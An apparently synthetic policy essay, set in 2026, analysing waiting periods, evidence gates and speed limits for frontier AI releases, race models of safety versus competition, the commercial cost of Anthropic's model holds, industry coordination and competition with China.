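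Gan therefore finds that an early pause is usually best, whereas Bostrom would move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence and pause briefly before full deployment. They disagree about how useful early research is. Bostrom expects safety work to go much faster once researchers can study the real system. When Gan assumes that stronger models make safety research three times as productive and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the first day to month nine. Gan's figures follow from judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and he describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates.

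### Minimum wait plus gate

When a rule combines a minimum wait with an evidence gate, testers work during the wait, so the gate often adds no delay. In the invented case, the tests finish on day 14, and adding them to the 60-day wait avoids eight more flaws per 100 models without further delaying any sound model.

The combination also limits the damage if one part fails. If the tests were worthless, a gate that opened on day 14 would miss 0.179 flaws per model, but adding the 60-day wait would reduce that to 0.137.

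To enforce this design, an inspector must be able to confirm which model is waiting, when its wait began and how the company has used it since. The pass marks must be in writing before the tests start, and somebody outside the company should judge the results. The rule must also set a minimum amount of use. Otherwise a developer could give the model to ten customers, wait 60 days and learn almost nothing. Regulators could measure that use by borrowing the weighting that drug trials apply to participants who have not finished the trial.

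Companies will probably ask for a maximum wait too, but a regulator can't always guarantee both safety and a deadline. In Gan's scenario, the final model's danger must fall by a factor of 57 to stay under a monthly risk limit. That means halving it about 5.8 times, and each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, for a total of at least 17 months. The deadline is 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. A law with both an evidence gate and a maximum wait therefore has to specify which takes priority.

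### A wait that an agency can extend

Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency lengthen the wait. The stopping rule suggests by how much. Suppose that testers see something ambiguous that is three times as likely if the model has a flaw as it is if the model is sound. The evidence triples the odds of a flaw, so it takes an additional

m × ln 3

quiet days to bring them back down. With m at 60 days, that is 66 days. A sign that is ten times as likely with a flaw justifies 138 more days. These extensions depend only on the strength of the evidence and the speed at which flaws appear, so people who disagree about the cost of a disaster can still agree on them.

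*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends this kind of adjustment as the default for new technologies, on the grounds that regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly finds that adjusting development quotas as the regulator's beliefs change gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what else the company might learn.

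A regulator can extend a wait sensibly only if it hears about problems in time. If it learned of them as late as the Australian agency did in the Medicare case, it would let a 60-day wait expire. The law therefore needs to require prompt incident reports, penalize withholding them, and let the regulator order further tests.

It also needs a default for what happens if the agency does nothing. If the wait ends automatically, an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined. If the wait continues until the agency approves the model, the agency can block it indefinitely without giving a reason. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one. A compromise is to let each extension expire after a set time unless the agency publishes new reasons, such as an ambiguous result and the tests that would settle it.

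### An interval that grows with the step

A larger step is more likely to bring a new flaw, so it should have a longer interval. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each point on Epoch AI's index adds two percentage points to the chance of a flaw that only use reveals. With m at 60 days and L at 6,000, the stopping rule gives these waits:

| Size of step | Chance of a flaw | Wait |
|---|---|---|
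| 0.5 points | 1% | 0 |
| 1.9 points, typical in early 2026 | 3.8% | 82 days |
| 5 points | 10% | 144 days |
| 10 points | 20% | 193 days |

A developer could exploit the first row by advancing five points in ten half-point steps without ever waiting. To prevent this, the regulator has to add up all the steps taken since the last completed wait, as annawang's proposal does. A simpler solution is a speed limit that requires a set number of days for every point of progress, so that a developer gains nothing by splitting a step.

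Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a theoretical case for such a limit in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, learning comes both from the passage of time and from scaling up the technology. A regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result for society whatever the company privately learns, even if the company gains more from success or loses less from disaster than everyone else.

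The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and companies can't go faster. A company that goes slower must have learned something worrying or want to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator has no reason to abandon the limit later, so the policy doesn't depend on anyone keeping a years-old promise.

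The proof assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced. It doesn't give a specific limit, because that depends on the regulator's own estimates of the benefits and dangers. A limit of 60 days per five points would allow 30 points a year. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so that limit would have no effect unless the pace more than doubled.

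The third assumption is the hardest to meet. A regulator would have to measure each model before its developer takes the next step, using tests that the developer can't influence. The uncertainty range around GPT-4's score on Epoch's index is more than nine points wide, which at 12 days per point would leave the required interval uncertain by over 100 days. Developers would also have a motive to make their models score badly. Computing power is easier to measure, but it doesn't reflect improvements in methods. By comparison, an inspector enforcing a lag on the models used for research only has to find out which model the researchers are using, as Gan notes.

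## Can a company afford to wait while its rivals do not?

The stopping rule assumes that each day of waiting does the same harm, but for a company with competitors the harm depends on how far behind they are. Companies held back models and training runs several times in 2026, and so far none has visibly lost many customers as a result. But their leads are short, and they have promised to speed up when a rival comes close.

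### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Several teams compete to be first to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

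c − s,

and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. After a disaster, every team gets nothing.

The number μ measures how much skill matters. When it is large, a talented team can take every precaution and still win, but when it is small, the teams are so evenly matched that skipping precautions decides the race.

How much the teams mind losing matters too. In the original paper, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

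Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Doing so is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore cuts corners if s is greater than Δ/e, and the most safety the leader can afford is

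s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing half as much (e at 0.5), it could maintain a level of 0.6.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, a little extra safety helps a team in the 1/n of races that it wins, where n is the number of teams. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by the extra safety divided by μ, and each lost win leaves the team worse off by es. The two effects balance when 1/n = es/μ, so every team chooses s = μ/(ne), again up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).

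The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas when e is 1.

| Teams | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and safer when skill matters more (a higher μ). Knowing more about capabilities tends to raise the risk, because a close runner-up learns that a small cut in safety would be enough to win. Reducing enmity (e) helps a great deal. With five teams, public capabilities and μ at 2, halving e cuts the risk from 67% to 45%. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for real companies.

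### What the model leaves out

Frontier companies have so far run many small races rather than one big one. The top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands about every seven weeks, so a company that loses it can try again soon. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds of development, in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly. In the model, developers who ignore safety win if the final prize is only a few rounds away, but earnings along the way matter more if it is far off.

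Recursive self-improvement could turn the present series of small races into a single decisive one, because the first company to achieve it might gain a permanent lead. A company that believes this will be least willing to wait when waiting matters most. Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to worry about this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that a waiting period is meant to slow.

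The model also leaves out legal liability. A company that causes harm through carelessness may have to pay damages, which gives that company, but not its rivals, a reason to be careful. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to keep that liability in force alongside new safety laws but doesn't think it is enough by itself. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages does more to prevent a break-in at one customer's network than a catastrophe.

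AI companies partly share a reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did not cause it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' caution as well as its own, but it can't fully protect itself by waiting if its rivals don't.

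*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a terrible risk need not make every company stop, if moving first brings an advantage and the disaster would hit everybody. Suppose, for example, that moving first is worth B, and that whoever does so has a probability p of causing a disaster that does D in damage to every company. A company that moves first gets B − pD. If it waits and a rival moves instead, it gets −pD, which is worse by B however large D is.

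That conclusion depends on the rival going ahead whatever the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about competition between countries, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.) Suppose a disaster would be 100 times as bad as the prize would be good, and has a 5% chance of happening. A selfish company then does better by waiting if this lowers the rival's chance of going ahead by more than 20 percentage points. Much of the disagreement over whether a company should wait alone is about whether its rivals would follow.

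### How long are the leads?

In the race model, the size of a leader's lead roughly determines how cautious it can be without falling behind. Estimates of real leads differ depending on which rival the leader is compared with.

| Who is behind | Estimated lag behind the leading US models | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other US frontier companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| Open models, which anyone can download | About 4 months behind closed models | Epoch AI |
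| Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
| Chinese models, by date of release | About 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, allowing for unreleased US ones | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese models, if they couldn't follow US work | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk |

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei gave his estimates when he announced the delay in pretraining. Epoch's four-month figure comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average for China because US companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

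Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These figures give a rough idea of what a company would lose by waiting alone. If a lead of "a few months" over another US company means three months, the 14-day wait would use up about 40% of it, and the 60-day wait would leave the company about a month behind. But if every US company waited 60 days, they would lose about 60% of a seven-month lead over China and still be ahead.

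A company with a short lead can wait only about 14 days if its rivals don't wait too. This may answer Häggström's objection that Amodei recommends a much longer wait for everyone than his own company observes, but it doesn't show that 14 days is long enough to be useful.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" for such a close race. Lifland estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They may both be right, since a model can reach customers six weeks late even though the research behind it hardly slows. But if Lifland is right, the delay barely slows the company's progress, so it is a poor test of whether a company can slow down and stay competitive.

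### Evidence that rivals shorten the wait

On 17 January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. Three days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. A week after that, Altman praised R1 on X and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". o3-mini came out on 31 January, about when he had originally said it would. His promise is good evidence that a rival's release made OpenAI want to hurry, but not that the release shortened anyone's tests.

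GPT-5.2 is a stronger case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index on 18 November 2025, and at the start of December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December. It came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the date. Even if The Verge is right, the launch moved by a few weeks at most, and nobody has published which tests, if any, OpenAI cut. But testers had complained in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving them less time so that it could keep up with competitors.

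Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition is easier to meet once a rival has released a dangerous system. If every company had such a clause, a careless release by one could allow all the others to loosen their requirements.

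Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. The promise dated from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its strongest commitment applies when pausing would hurt its competitive position least. This is close to the race model's prediction that the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

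Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed with their own policies within months of Anthropic's first one. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a long pause is a much greater sacrifice for a company than a practice that helps it recruit, so rivals may copy the practice but not the pause. thezvi adds that a company has to keep racing to have this influence, which pushes the others to race too.

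### What the Mythos hold cost

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). It feared attackers would use them to find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser (thezvi, *Claude Mythos*). In the meantime, it gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could fix their software first.

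Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But the hold still gave defenders a head start. Anthropic did not say until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model.

Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Epoch's index is consistent with that. OpenAI set two new records while Anthropic was waiting, and when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it beat the second record by only 0.8 points, or about three weeks of normal progress. Nobody has published a score that shows how far ahead Anthropic was in February, so the only estimate of the loss is Amodei's.

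Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked at the time whether talk of danger was marketing, or a way to hide a shortage of computing power to serve the public. The danger could have been real in either case, but a company that couldn't have served many customers anyway gave up less by waiting.

The hold left no obvious mark on revenue. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, and second-quarter revenue had grown by 145%. Working backwards gives roughly these figures:

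| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Status of Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Anthropic first had them in February |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Held back until June |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | Generally available |

Growth was therefore fastest while Anthropic was holding back its best model, and slowed after the release. thezvi blames the slowdown on other things, including customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Revenue might have grown even faster without the hold, and nobody can measure the sales Anthropic would have made. Even so, the company held back its most capable model for four months and still more than doubled its revenue in a quarter.

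An earlier wait may have done more commercial harm. Anthropic could have released a chatbot shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but held back because it didn't want to start a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI started the race anyway and became the company most people knew. A company probably loses much more by being late with the first product in a new market than with the next version of an established product.

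### What the autumn's delays cost

OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September 2026, but according to thezvi, Anthropic still struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. This is encouraging for companies that want to wait, but the evidence is biased, because companies tend to hold back unusually capable models, which sell well once released. A company with a mediocre model might lose many more customers during the same pause.

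The case against delay is that a frontier model earns most of its money early. Willison (2026) quotes an argument by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. Anthropic's prospectus supports the general point. In its latest reported quarter, more than 80% of revenue came from models less than six months old. At third-quarter rates, such models bring in about $1 billion a week.

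Customers can keep paying for the current model during a six-week delay, though, so the delay wouldn't cost $6 billion. It would cost the extra money they would have spent on the better model, plus whatever they take to a competitor. The loss to competitors could be large. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time.

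Anthropic has enough cash for a short wait. It had about $132 billion available at the end of June. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six weeks at that rate would cost about $2 billion, which the company could pay even if every chip stood idle. A long wait would be harder to afford because Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its first-half pace. Those contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and the company owes most of the money whether or not it has a new model to run.

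The delay in pretraining also takes staff away from other work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Together they are only a few per cent of its staff of about 5,300. But the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and the second includes senior technical leaders, so the effect on research is probably large relative to their number.

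Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't prove that the market likes waiting, because Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay a month earlier, along with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors.

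It is too early to know how much the hold on new general releases will hurt Anthropic. The company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and announced the hold three weeks later, so its customers still have a recent model. The typical gap between its record-setting models in early 2026 was 56 days. Another gap of that length would end in early January, so customers may not miss out on a new model until then.

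Anthropic's rivals have kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article about Amodei's essay. Coding is one of the main uses of Claude, so a long hold would give customers a good reason to try a competing model.

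### Making everyone wait

The simplest remedy is a law that applies to every frontier company. Suppose company A is 40 days ahead of company B. If A alone waits 60 days, B ends up 20 days ahead. If both wait, A keeps its 40-day lead. Amodei argues that voluntary promises can't achieve this, because the public is at risk if even one company doesn't comply. Similarly, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted everything else to apply across the industry. The 14-day wait, announced a month later, goes slightly beyond that position.

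One objection is that such laws protect the companies already ahead. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that rules aimed at firms with many lawyers let those firms write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. Tech Trenches argues that a new challenger would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with a fraction of the money.

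These burdens are real, but not all of them favour the leader. A waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the company in front and gives those behind it time to catch up. Testing and paperwork weigh more on small companies, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small budget. A government could pay for the tests or, as Amodei proposes, exempt companies until their models come close to the frontier.

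The suspicion that incumbents write the details to suit themselves is better founded. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the part on state law, and Amodei's November essay argues that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

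Official review can also create queues. In the earlier example of seven companies that each produce a model every 49 days, a regulator receives one model a week. If its only team needs ten days per model, each model waits three days longer than the one before it. After a year, a new model would wait about five months for its review to start. Companies would then be tempted to submit unfinished models to reserve a place. A second team would remove the queue in this example, so the objection applies mainly to laws that require review but don't fund enough staff.

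### Agreeing to wait

Companies could also agree on waits among themselves, without a law on every detail. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A narrow exemption would have precedents. Since 1984, American companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have faced lower damages if a court later finds that the venture broke antitrust law.

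Customers have a lot to lose if an exemption is too broad. Prices for AI text processing fell 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Companies allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily end up discussing what to charge for it. An exemption would be safer if it covered only training and the use of new models in research, and if a government official attended the meetings.

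A company will keep its side of an agreement only if it can tell that the others are keeping theirs. Embedded evaluators could check this, but the race model gives them reason to be careful about what they publish. A company needs to know that its rival is waiting, but not how capable the rival's unreleased model is. In the race model, knowing a rival's capabilities makes corner-cutting more tempting. The public has a strong interest in the finding, in METR's report on Anthropic, that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, but the same finding could persuade a competitor to hurry. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

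### Would China catch up?

American politicians most often object that China would use the time to take the lead. Amodei gives this as a reason for rejecting a full pause. ChinaTalk argues that the danger is smaller than it seems, because Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, buy similar training data more cheaply a few months later, and copy methods that have already worked.

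The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead by copying the outputs of American models. If American companies held back new models for six months, their Chinese competitors would lose six months of new material to copy, and the real gap might stay about the same or even widen.

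Slowing research itself would shorten the lead more. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so on the same trend each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months. If the American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose about three months, which is a quarter of the 13-month advantage but nearly half of their actual seven-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions like this would shorten the lead without eliminating it.

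Some of this reasoning may already be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies would lose less data when American ones delay a release, but they should fall further behind even without a delay. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, though. Delaying releases also does nothing to stop someone stealing a model's weights, and such a theft would wipe out much of a lead at once.

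Amodei wants to lengthen the lead as well as use it, by tightening controls on the export of advanced chips. In the race model, a larger lead (Δ) allows more safety. But stricter export controls might also increase enmity and make an agreement with China less likely. The United States and China have begun to cooperate on a small scale, and in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. A shared waiting period would be far harder to verify than an incident report, since each side would have to let outsiders see which models its researchers were using.

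The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown within the United States alone is not enough. Even the most optimistic estimate in the table above gives the United States a lead of only 13 to 14 months. Lifland prefers an international agreement because he thinks safety will take many years, and no domestic rule could provide that much time without giving up the lead. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the United States could get part of that time alone but would need China's cooperation for the rest.
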